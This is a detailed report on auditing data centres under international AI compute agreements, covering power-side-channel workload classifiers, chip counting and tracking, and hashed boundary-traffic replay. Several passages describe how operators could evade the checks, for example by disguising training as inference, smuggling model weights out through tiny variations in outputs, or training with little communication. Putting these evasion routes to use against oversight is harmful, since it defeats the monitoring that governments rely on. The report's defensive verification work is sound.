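AI chips can also run climate models and other scientific simulations. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip's firmware to tell these from training, and would have exempted some chips from taking snapshots. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer had agreed to submit. Baker and colleagues offer several alternatives:

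- The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network, which the auditor could then check like any other AI job.
- The auditor could develop a separate check for the job. Some results are easy to verify, as in cryptocurrency mining.
- The auditor could classify the job from its code or from how it moves data.
- If the job isn't sensitive, the operator could simply show it to the auditor.

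The auditor can also ask whether the claimed work makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

Other customers' usage is harder to check because they never agreed to an audit. To verify a customer's inference, the auditor may need samples of the customer's queries, which could include medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers keep their own logs and produce them on request, and that the operator delete stored data after perhaps a few days. Customers with little data could just confirm what they did. This is safe only if the auditor checks the identities of some of them. In the example, the small customers' 8 million chip-hours would be enough for a run above 10^25 FLOP if those customers were all one company.

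If a remainder is too large to ignore, the auditor could first ask the operator to explain it, then take more samples from the chips in question before asking for anything more intrusive.

### Telling training from inference

The biggest entry in the account after the declared run is 52 million chip-hours of inference. If a sensor could confirm that those chips were not training, the auditor wouldn't need to read anybody's queries. Kimpson's current measurements came from an NVIDIA H200 NVL. Several other recent tests used different sensors or a different scale.

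Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 ten million times a second, using a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the current in a cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise by the power draw as the chip updated the model's parameters.

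In continuous use, the classifier could make about 500 errors a day for each chip even at 97% accuracy, because a day contains 17,280 five-second periods. Combining many readings would remove most of the random errors, but not those that an unusual job causes every time. Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training that they had disguised as inference in four ways, but a determined operator could try others.

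*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from the power draw of a whole facility. In ordinary large-scale training the chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together with each round of updates. The method tracks this rhythm as it drifts over time. In simulations of a data centre that had declared only inference, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

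They then simulated eight ways to hide the training. Only one worked, extreme variation in the amount of work per round, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training experiments, this variation also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

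These results are encouraging for auditing a data centre that claims to do no training. On the example campus, however, the declared run would produce its own rhythm, so a single meter for the whole building might not show a second run. The auditor would do better to meter the other 40,000 chips separately.

Chips also report their own activity, which saves the cost of new sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier for these reports and a data set of 93 training jobs, 59 of which the researchers had disguised, 40 inference jobs and 19 non-AI jobs. A rival method called WAVE identifies inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the detailed counters it relies on add between 12 and 53 times the job's normal resource use. Built-in reports are vulnerable because the operator controls the machine that produces them. On the Manifund grant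 page *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the developer of a similar classifier says that an operator could insert false readings, and proposes using separate sensors instead.

Auditors accounting for compute need to know both whether training took place and how much. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post, describes an attempt to estimate a run's FLOP from power draw, memory use and traffic between chips, without seeing the code. The experiment used two NVIDIA V100s, a much older type of chip, and calibrated the estimate on 88 configurations of language-model training.

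A test on two chips may not show what would happen with 40,000. Gargiulo and Kulp measured only one chip, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated their data centre. Before these tests, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to cheat. They considered it more feasible if the auditor could see the code for a limited time, because the auditor would then have correctly labelled examples of the operator's real work. The new results suggest that their view was a little pessimistic for single chips and simulated data centres, but don't show how well the method would work in a real data centre with a hostile operator.

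### Cost, tenants and unfinished sensors

Accounting for a whole data centre costs more than checking one run. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping errors small might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. The auditor would also need a trusted cluster to check the declared jobs. Shavit's design adds the cost of pausing chips, storing transcripts and replaying parts of runs. Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% increase in their compute bill far more readily than a 20% increase, but doesn't estimate the actual increase.

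Inspectors may be a smaller expense. Shavit estimates that auditors would need about 232,000 inspections a year to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes the chips already have working snapshot firmware.

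Unrelated tenants have a stronger complaint, since they would bear some of the intrusion without having trained anything. Baker and colleagues answer this by limiting the duty to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, so a bank with 200 chips would have nothing to declare. The limit fits the EU threshold fairly well, since 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days in the example. Baker and colleagues say it may be practical to raise the limit to hundreds of thousands of chips. That would spare more tenants, but it would also exempt the whole example campus.

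A high limit means tenants have less to declare, but the building's meters still record the power that the bank's chips draw, and the auditor still has to decide that those chips belong to a small customer. The readings could expose some information about the bank, though a coarse meter reveals less than a look at the bank's data would.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to audit many tenants without asking for their code. The operator could use a fast network to connect the chips within groups of, say, 128, and limit the bandwidth between each group and the outside. Inference could continue because text queries and answers need little bandwidth, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. The auditor would inspect the wiring and monitor the equipment. This would suit customers who only run finished models, but it would seriously restrict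 a cloud provider that wants to rent the same chips for training next month.

The sensors are the least developed part. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes their readings as noisy and coarse, but adds that coarse readings are an advantage where governments worry about commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors will always leave a margin of error. They think such sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared compute is not yet dangerous. They would combine them with whistleblower programmes and staff interviews.

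An agreement could take effect before better sensors exist if governments were willing to give inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start by counting the chips in a building and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes any. The auditor would then have a reliable total, but would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

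## Extending the audit to the campus and to undeclared sites

A complete account of one building does not cover the building next door. Suppose all 100,000 chips in the example campus's declared building did exactly what the operator reported, but the operator has another 40,000 chips in a second hall that it never mentioned. The operator could have used the second hall to train an unreported model for the whole 90 days, and the account of the first building would still balance.

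The widest audits cover the rest of the campus, the operator's other sites and any other place that might hold AI chips. They depend more on knowing where all the chips are than on measuring what the chips do.

### Why a building is a weak boundary

An operator can connect chips in one hall to a training job in another. Extending the audit to the whole campus covers this, but a job can also extend beyond the campus. Harack and colleagues made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will spread large runs over distant sites, and operators are already building for this. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had linked its new AI data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that the two could work together on training.

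Linking two large campuses with dedicated fibre is much easier than combining many small sites over ordinary connections. The largest successful "decentralized" training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Scott Alexander's essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten. But smaller runs can still matter to an auditor. About 3,200 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and four linked sites could do the same with 800 chips each if the links didn't slow them down.

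Linked sites also make it harder to audit the declared run. A reader of Naci's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* asked whether the proposal would have to forbid training across several data centres, because data leaving one site might go to chips that nobody monitors. The reader suggested that the auditor could monitor every site in the run and check that all the data leaving one arrived at another. This would work only if the operator had declared every site.

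### Inspecting a whole campus

On a campus, inspectors first need to find out whether the operator has declared all the chips there. They could start by comparing the site's floor plans and power supply with the declaration.

Inspectors can roughly check the declared number of chips against the campus's power supply. If each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the 100,000 declared chips would need 140 megawatts. If the campus's power connection can supply 200 megawatts, the remaining 60 megawatts could run about 43,000 more chips. There may be an innocent reason for the spare capacity, such as a hall that the operator plans to open next year, and the inspectors can visit that hall to check that it is empty.

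The comparison is much less useful for small discrepancies. The 3,200 chips in the earlier calculation would draw about 4.5 megawatts, or 3% of what the declared chips use, and a change in the weather could alter the cooling load by the same amount. To find a group of chips that small, the inspectors have to count the chips. They can compare serial numbers with the operator's list, but they also need to look for racks that aren't on the list, which means opening every room big enough to hold one. They can find a room missing from the plans by measuring the building, or by following the power cables and cooling pipes to where they end.

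After the count, the inspectors can leave cameras and seals behind, as the IAEA does at declared nuclear facilities. Uppsala University (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with continuous monitoring as the main check and on-site inspections as the backup.

Inspectors could also stay permanently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has drafted an agreement along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and monitored those above 10^22. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

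Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips in those facilities, at least until chips had tamper-resistant features that could do some of the checking. Operators would therefore get no warning of a particular visit and no chance to refuse one. The length of notice matters much more with occasional visits, because an operator with a month to prepare can move equipment.

MIRI also published an annotated draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its Article V, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, which MIRI considers a modest burden because cloud customers already work this way. The draft also discourages keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, since this could make the chips harder to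 monitor. MIRI concedes in the notes that separating the two might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building.

### Following chips from the factory to the rack

However carefully inspectors count the chips at declared sites, they need to know how many chips exist before they can tell whether any are missing:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips known to be destroyed.

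New chips are relatively easy to count because only a few companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how governments could restrict sales to licensed customers and put auditors in the factories. If many small data centres can work as one, auditors who search only for very large buildings will miss them. Tracking chips helps auditors find these sites because each one needs chips.

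Chips already sold are harder to trace. Sales records identify the first buyer, who may have resold the chips or moved them. A chip could instead report its location, perhaps only approximately, without anyone having to visit it. It would prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Smuggling in violation of American export controls gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An auditor relying on this evidence couldn't tell whether the missing chips would fill three campuses the size of the example or sixteen.

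Export controls are a hard test, though, because the receiving country's government doesn't have to help enforce them. If a treaty required China to declare its chips, a smuggled chip would be counted as long as it was in a declared Chinese data centre. A government that helps its companies hide chips is a more serious problem. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for auditing AI compute between rival states, raised this problem and pointed out that the scheme would at least need chip tracking that both sides trusted. The author agreed that the problem was very important but had left it out because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

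### Finding sites that nobody declared

If the count shows that chips are missing, the auditor has to find them. Even if the count balances, the records behind it could be false. Governments can look for undeclared sites without entering them, using satellite images, electricity data, customs and financial records, and informants. All of these work better on large sites. The notes to *Article V* give rough judgments of how hard sites of different sizes would be to find. The table's last two columns show how long each number of H100s would take to reach MIRI's limit and the EU's threshold at 40% utilisation.

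| Chips at the site | How hard it would be to find | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 290 days | 8 years |

A site with a few thousand chips is the main worry for an auditor enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP. It could train a model above the limit within a few months, and the notes' conclusions become uncertain for sites of this size. MIRI's limit is ten times lower, so about 320 chips could exceed it in 90 days, and a site that small may be hard to find from outside. MIRI therefore also relies heavily on records, informants and a ban on some AI research. The notes also suggest a staged start, in which owners would declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within ten days and those with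 more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods, but also give states more time to hide chips.

These judgments are informed guesses. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* warns that many of its figures need further study. Public evidence gives some support for the top of the table and much less for the middle.

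Satellite images can show very large data centres and their cooling equipment, which gives a rough indication of how much computing they do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as one check among several, partly because companies' own publications aren't reliable enough alone. Researchers who estimate a site's cooling capacity from its visible equipment can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how fast the fans run. They also expect to miss some sites below 100 megawatts that never appear in the news or in existing databases. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site just below that size could hold about 70,000 chips.

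*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a data set of over 500 systems, compiled from public information, that probably covers only 10% to 20% of those in existence. Most of the missing systems presumably belong to owners who hadn't published the details but weren't trying to hide them. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they should find more than outside researchers do, but they don't publish how often they miss something.

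A system with more than 100,000 chips can use as much electricity as a medium-sized city, which is hard to hide from the grid operator. A site with 1,000 chips would need only about 1.4 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory might use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected the rhythm of training in simulated power readings, and this rhythm could help distinguish such a site from a factory, but only if the building had a suitable meter. A site with its own generators might not appear in the grid's records.

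**Business records and witnesses.** Governments can require owners to report clusters, examine chip distributors' sales and finances, and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. If the answers conflict, they can send the police. These are probably the best ways to find small clusters in a country whose government wants to find them. According to the notes, these methods may not be enough if that government is undermining the search. Other countries would then depend on their own intelligence and on people willing to talk. *Article X* in If Anyone Builds It provides for both. A division of the treaty's agency would receive intelligence from member states, and confidential channels would accept reports, which could be anonymous.

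Several arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union protected each side's right to watch the other by satellite and similar means. Uppsala University suggests that an AI treaty would also benefit from a promise not to obstruct such monitoring, which might cover power use, chip tracking and cloud services.

None of these methods shows what the chips in a building are doing, so a strong suspicion would eventually lead to a request for entry. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III* would require a majority vote of an elected Executive Council, with one vote per member, for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). A suspected country could not block the visit by itself. The council in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with only the United States and China, so if it also decided by majority, either country could veto an inspection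 of its own sites.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, the most detailed recent plan for near-total coverage. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Unlike MIRI, it would let companies keep training more capable models, up to a ceiling that the two countries would raise together.

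The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to the other's whitesites to install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it. The equipment would take another year or two to develop. Astral Codex Ten's essay on chip regulation sets out the duties:

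- Chip factories would register with their government and accept inspections.
- Buyers would do the same, and would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres would register, accept inspections and meet high standards of security against cyber-attack.
- Chips in those data centres would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time.
- A data centre that trained models would publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and somebody would have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run.

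Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan but isn't one of its named authors, reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unmonitored. The optimistic end of the project's 80% confidence interval for the unmonitored share is about 0.1%.

In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If even 0.1% of them escaped monitoring, that would be 200,000, twice as many as the example campus has. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could do about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 60 times the EU threshold. If 1.5% escaped, that would be 3 million. One branch of the scenario includes a hidden project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s.

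Plan A therefore wouldn't prevent a state from training a large model in secret. Instead, Plan A argues that a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have much less compute than the monitored ones. It calculates that a state using 1.5% of its compute in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also argues, with less confidence, that other countries would probably discover a project with 500,000 chips at some point after it began. Plan A may be enough for an agreement meant to keep rivals from overtaking each other, but it would leave far too many chips unmonitored for one meant to prevent every run above 10^25 FLOP.

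The argument also depends on how efficient training algorithms are. If researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a hidden project can do ten times as much with the same chips. Alexander accepts that an agreement of this kind would stop working once small academic clusters could train dangerous models, because a few such clusters would be easy to hide.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the two countries would get this far. Each would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. Friedman adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection as not started or not on track, although the scenario has worldwide enforcement in place after about three years. The project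 also estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the technology. They think verifying rules for AI in data centres could become possible within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the equipment. That doesn't answer Friedman's political objection. Friedman would begin with something much smaller, such as limited inspections of declared civilian clusters. Inspectors could learn a good deal about those clusters but would have no right to look for a second, undeclared campus.

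### Does this amount to general surveillance?

Several critics of Plan A said its rules would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". A government that wants to know where every AI chip is must record who buys them and inspect private buildings. If it also searches for undeclared sites, it will look at the power use and finances of people who have no AI chips.

In the essay on chip regulation, Alexander replies that the United States already regulates some prescription drugs similarly. Factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, and the pharmacies that buy from them, must register and accept inspections. The pharmacies enter each sale to a patient in a database that doctors can consult. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Few people would say they live in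 a surveillance state because of them. Chip rules should be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories and larger companies own them. Alexander guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

Most people would have nothing to register. An H100 costs about $40,000, so phones and laptops don't contain one. Plan A estimates that somebody would need to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which even a government could hardly do in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI. MIRI's 16-chip limit would also spare nearly all hobbyists, although the limit might have to fall to eight, according to the notes to its draft.

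The comparison with medicines works well for the companies that make, buy and house AI chips, but less well for the search for undeclared sites. Pharmacy inspections cover registered businesses, whereas searching for hidden chips is closer to policing illegal drugs. Alexander's essay itself cites the ban on cocaine as an example of enforcement that reduced liberty more widely, through no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. How intrusive a chip search became would depend on the size of cluster the government was trying to find. Looking for sites with 10,000 chips would mean examining a fairly small number of large buildings and their power supplies, while looking for clusters of 16 could extend to any office with a server room.

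## Checking what crosses the boundary instead of looking inside

An auditor may be able to cover every chip in a declared data centre, while seeing almost nothing of the chips' work, by monitoring the data that enters and leaves the building. A secretly trained model is of little use to its owner unless its weights, or at least its answers, get out, and a data centre has far fewer external cables than chips.

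Suppose again that all 100,000 chips on the example campus are in one declared building. The operator says that 60,000 were used for the declared run and the other 40,000 for answering customers' queries. The auditor wants to check this without reading the queries.

### Recording the traffic

The auditor can keep a record of the traffic without keeping the traffic itself by storing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can work out the data from its hash, or in practice find other data with the same hash. So once the operator has handed over a hash, it can't later pass off different data as the original.

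The recording scheme that Cankaya and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The operator routes every connection between the chips and the outside world through a gateway device. Physical monitoring of the building makes sure that there is no other way in or out.
2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites the free fields in each packet's address label with random values, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information. Each side commits to its own random numbers before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result.
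3. The gateway hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the auditor. A passive splitter, which is just fused glass fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the operator an identical copy. The operator can then confirm that nothing except hashes went to the auditor. Both sides note when each hash arrived.
4. The operator stores the contents and a record of which job produced them.
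5. At any later date, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching contents and the job's inputs to a secure facility, which reruns the job and hashes the result. The new hash should match the old one.

In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each. One query produced a 120-token answer and the next a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so an operator challenged on it has to rerun both queries and reproduce exactly the same 150 packets.

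The auditor needs only a small sample of records, for the same reason that it can inspect a small sample of chips. If the operator misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the storage needed for 100,000 chips, the size of the example campus. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and a chat service adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, a year of output comes to about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Compression and less wasteful formatting could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude.

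Hashes of very short messages are not private, because the auditor could hash every likely message and look for a match. A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so the auditor could easily identify a single token from its hash. The operator can prevent this by sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing larger groups of packets.

A successful challenge shows that the declared job produced that traffic, but not that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the boundary stops the results of hidden work from leaving but doesn't prevent the work itself. If the auditor verifies enough declared jobs, though, it can work out how much time the chips had left for other jobs.

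**Messages hidden in answers.** The largest remaining leak is in the model's output. Chips round their calculations slightly differently depending on how they divide the work, so a replay doesn't always choose the same token. If the auditor tolerates small differences, the operator can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 busy chips, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 40,000 inference chips on the example campus would need about 12 days. These figures assume the worst case, in which every chip is always busy and the operator controls every answer, but other leaks are tiny by comparison. Faking hardware failures, for instance, would carry about one kilobit a day.

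The remedy is to make the replay exact, which is possible if the operator records details such as the software versions, how many queries the chips processed together and how the model was split between chips. DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's output exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed, so exact replay may not be a great burden.

Many of the gateway's parts are already in use elsewhere, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to timestamp trading data precisely. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, so the demonstration would still have to show that the design works at full speed.

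### A system for governments that expect cheating

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) fits the gateway into a larger design for two rival governments. The paper is a working draft from MIRI that invites readers to find its mistakes. Under this design, the operator's confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The auditor gets hashes, and the replay takes place in an isolated room on the same site.

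The operator would also keep its existing chips, because new chips with built-in monitoring would take years to arrive and each government would suspect the other of tampering with them. The room would instead hold at least three small clusters from separate suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. All three would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave the room unless their outputs matched. Cankaya expects the system would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically acceptable.

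This scheme reveals very little data, but it still requires a lot of physical access. Somebody has to monitor who enters the building, which machines they touch, the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter. Sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, and inspectors would take randomly chosen optical parts away for examination. Inspectors would have a continuing presence in the building, though they wouldn't have to examine the inside of a chip, which is much harder.

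Random sampling suits this setting because a government that signs an agreement and then breaks it wants to stay hidden, and one failed challenge could expose it. Old records also stay useful, since an auditor with better software can re-examine them.

An auditor can't tell from a failed challenge alone why it failed. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it has plainly failed. If the replay gives a different result, the operator may have lied, but a software fault or a single flipped bit could also be the cause. Treating every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, but the checks won't deter anybody if the auditor accepts every excuse. Cankaya says that the two governments would have to agree on an investigation procedure beforehand but doesn't specify what it should contain.

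The method also suits inference better than training. The chips that serve one copy of a model exchange a lot of data with each other but little with anything else, so the operator could divide the 40,000 inference chips into groups of a few hundred, called pods, and put a tap on each. The declared training run, however, needs all of its 60,000 chips to exchange data constantly. The auditor could put a single boundary around all of them, or tap the fast network between them. That network carries so much data that the auditor would probably have to record random samples of it.

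### Whose machine does the replay?

A replay can prove different things depending on which side trusts the machine that performs it. An auditor that trusts the machine can be sure which program ran, including the model's weights. It can check the model against an approved list and look for forbidden uses. Without an approved list, it would have to decide from the code whether the program was training something. No method can do this for every possible program, and the operator might have disguised the code.

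The operator has good reason to dislike this arrangement because it must load its weights and its customers' queries onto a machine that a rival built. Cankaya's design surrounds the machine with splitters and one-way links to limit what could leak.

Even the auditor may struggle to obtain hardware that it trusts and that is fast enough for a large model. Cankaya suggests pairing a fast, untrusted machine with a very simple, trusted one. The simple machine gives the fast one the job's inputs but not the output that the operator claimed, then compares the claimed output with the fast machine's result. The fast machine can't fake a match without access to the claimed output.

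The secrets are safer if the replay runs on hardware that only the operator trusts, but the auditor then sees only hashes and a few outside measurements. It can confirm that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs and limit the data and computing time the replay uses, but it can't read the program. A training job would replay as faithfully as a chatbot's answer, so a match proves that the job is repeatable, not that it is permitted.

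Either way, the replay cluster can be small. Suppose it has 1% of the data centre's compute and each replay takes ten times as much compute as the original job. The auditor can then check one job in a thousand. An operator that ran 3,000 forbidden jobs would have about a 95% chance of being caught. This is reassuring only if 3,000 jobs can't add up to anything important, so each job has to be small.

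Training can also be replayed in small parts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company records hashes of the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers. The customer picks a few layers and training steps, and a protected area of a processor recalculates only those. On the example campus, an auditor could use something similar to spot-check the declared run, although rival governments would have less reason than a customer to trust the protected area.

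### Pieces too small to be training

An auditor who can't read the program needs a way to tell training from inference from the outside. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a workload is compartmentalised, meaning that the operator can divide it into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. They argue that inference naturally meets this definition and that training a leading model can't.

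To answer a query, a chip needs the query and a fixed model that the operator has already committed to with a hash. Even a query of a million tokens is only about two megabytes. The answer to one customer doesn't depend on the answer to another, so the auditor can replay any query on its own.

Training on a trillion tokens is a million times larger than that query, so it is far too big to count as one small job. The operator could try to present each training step as a separate job, since one step might process no more tokens than a long query. But each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, which are not part of the fixed model and would have to be supplied as input. For a trillion-parameter model, the weights and the other numbers that the training method carries forward take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, so each job would need an input five to ten million times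 larger than the query.

The auditor can check sizes and computing time on hardware that the operator trusts, so this approach may combine private replay with a useful conclusion. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while training a frontier model, even with a training method designed to evade them. This is a strong claim because it covers methods nobody has invented yet. A developer might find ways to shrink the data that each step passes on, but the reduction would have to be very large.

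A ban on training might no longer cover what governments worry about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a useful boundary as models gain more from extra computation while they are answering. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task looks like ordinary inference. A compartmentalised data centre couldn't use the results of those attempts to update a large model, but it could make the attempts continuously and another site could use the results.

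### Bandwidth limits

A simpler approach is to restrict the traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart suggested an early version, with slow connections between small groups of chips. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks at sites that only do inference.

Removing the fast network wouldn't be enough, because racks also have an ordinary network for queries, answers and loading models. By one informal estimate, the ordinary network can carry about one terabyte a second per rack, a quarter of what the fast one can carry. Inference needs only a few megabytes a second per rack by the same estimate, so the auditor might impose a limit of 10 megabytes a second without much harm to customers.

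In standard training, the racks share an update to every parameter after each step. At one byte per parameter, an update to a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte, so

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or a little over a day. The calculation behind each step might take ten seconds. At that rate, standard training would be hopeless.

However, developers can use low-communication training, in which each rack works on its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares a compressed summary of what changed. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, had the copies share an update every 30 steps and compressed it 146-fold. If the same figures held for a trillion-parameter model, four terabytes of changes would shrink to about 27 gigabytes, which would take around 46 minutes to send at the limit. The 30 steps would take five minutes to compute,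 so training would be about ten times slower than normal, rather than 10,000 times slower.

The tenfold figure is a rough extrapolation that nobody has tested. Covenant-72B used only 20 copies, whereas a large data centre would need thousands, and the method may work less well with so many. In a smaller experiment, a model with two billion parameters trained on 16 copies performed as well as one trained normally. Researchers have put much less effort into this kind of training than into standard training, so the slowdown could well shrink.

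On the example campus, a tenfold slowdown would not be enough to enforce a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If all 100,000 chips trained in secret at a tenth of their normal speed, they would do the work of 10,000 chips and reach the threshold in 29 days. A thousandfold slowdown would stretch this to about eight years. It would also be a sensible target under Plan A's most optimistic assumption, that 0.1% of the world's chips escape monitoring, because with any larger slowdown a cheat could do more with the unmonitored chips than with the monitored ones.

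Low-communication training also makes undeclared sites harder to recognise. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that such training can make each site's use of chips and bandwidth look like ordinary computing.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes that a router send each query to a randomly chosen pod, as an extra obstacle to using the pods as successive stages of one training job. The company's design needs no recording or replay, so the auditor would learn even less about the work than from hashes.

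The limit on data crossing the boundary has to apply in both directions. If the monitored chips generate attempts for reinforcement learning and a much smaller hidden site trains on them, the hidden site has to send the new weights back to the monitored chips. A tight limit on incoming data would slow this down, but it would also restrict AI agents that receive video of a screen. A tight limit on outgoing data would similarly restrict video generation. A limit of 10 megabytes per second per rack may be enough for text but very little else.

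### Memory wipes

Low-communication training works because a rack can build on its own progress between updates. The auditor could interrupt this by having the operator wipe each rack's memory at regular intervals and reload an approved model.

To prove that it has wiped a rack's memory, the operator fills all of that memory with random data that can't be compressed. The auditor then asks for the contents of random locations and times the replies. If the operator kept something else in memory, it would have to fetch or recalculate the missing data, which takes longer. The auditor must also be sure that the rack didn't use another machine's memory.

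Wipes work best together with a bandwidth limit. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack that the operator wiped an hour ago could have received at most 36 gigabytes. That is enough for one compressed update, but the rack has lost thousands of updates, which together change nearly every parameter. To catch up, it would need close to a terabyte, which would take more than a day to arrive.

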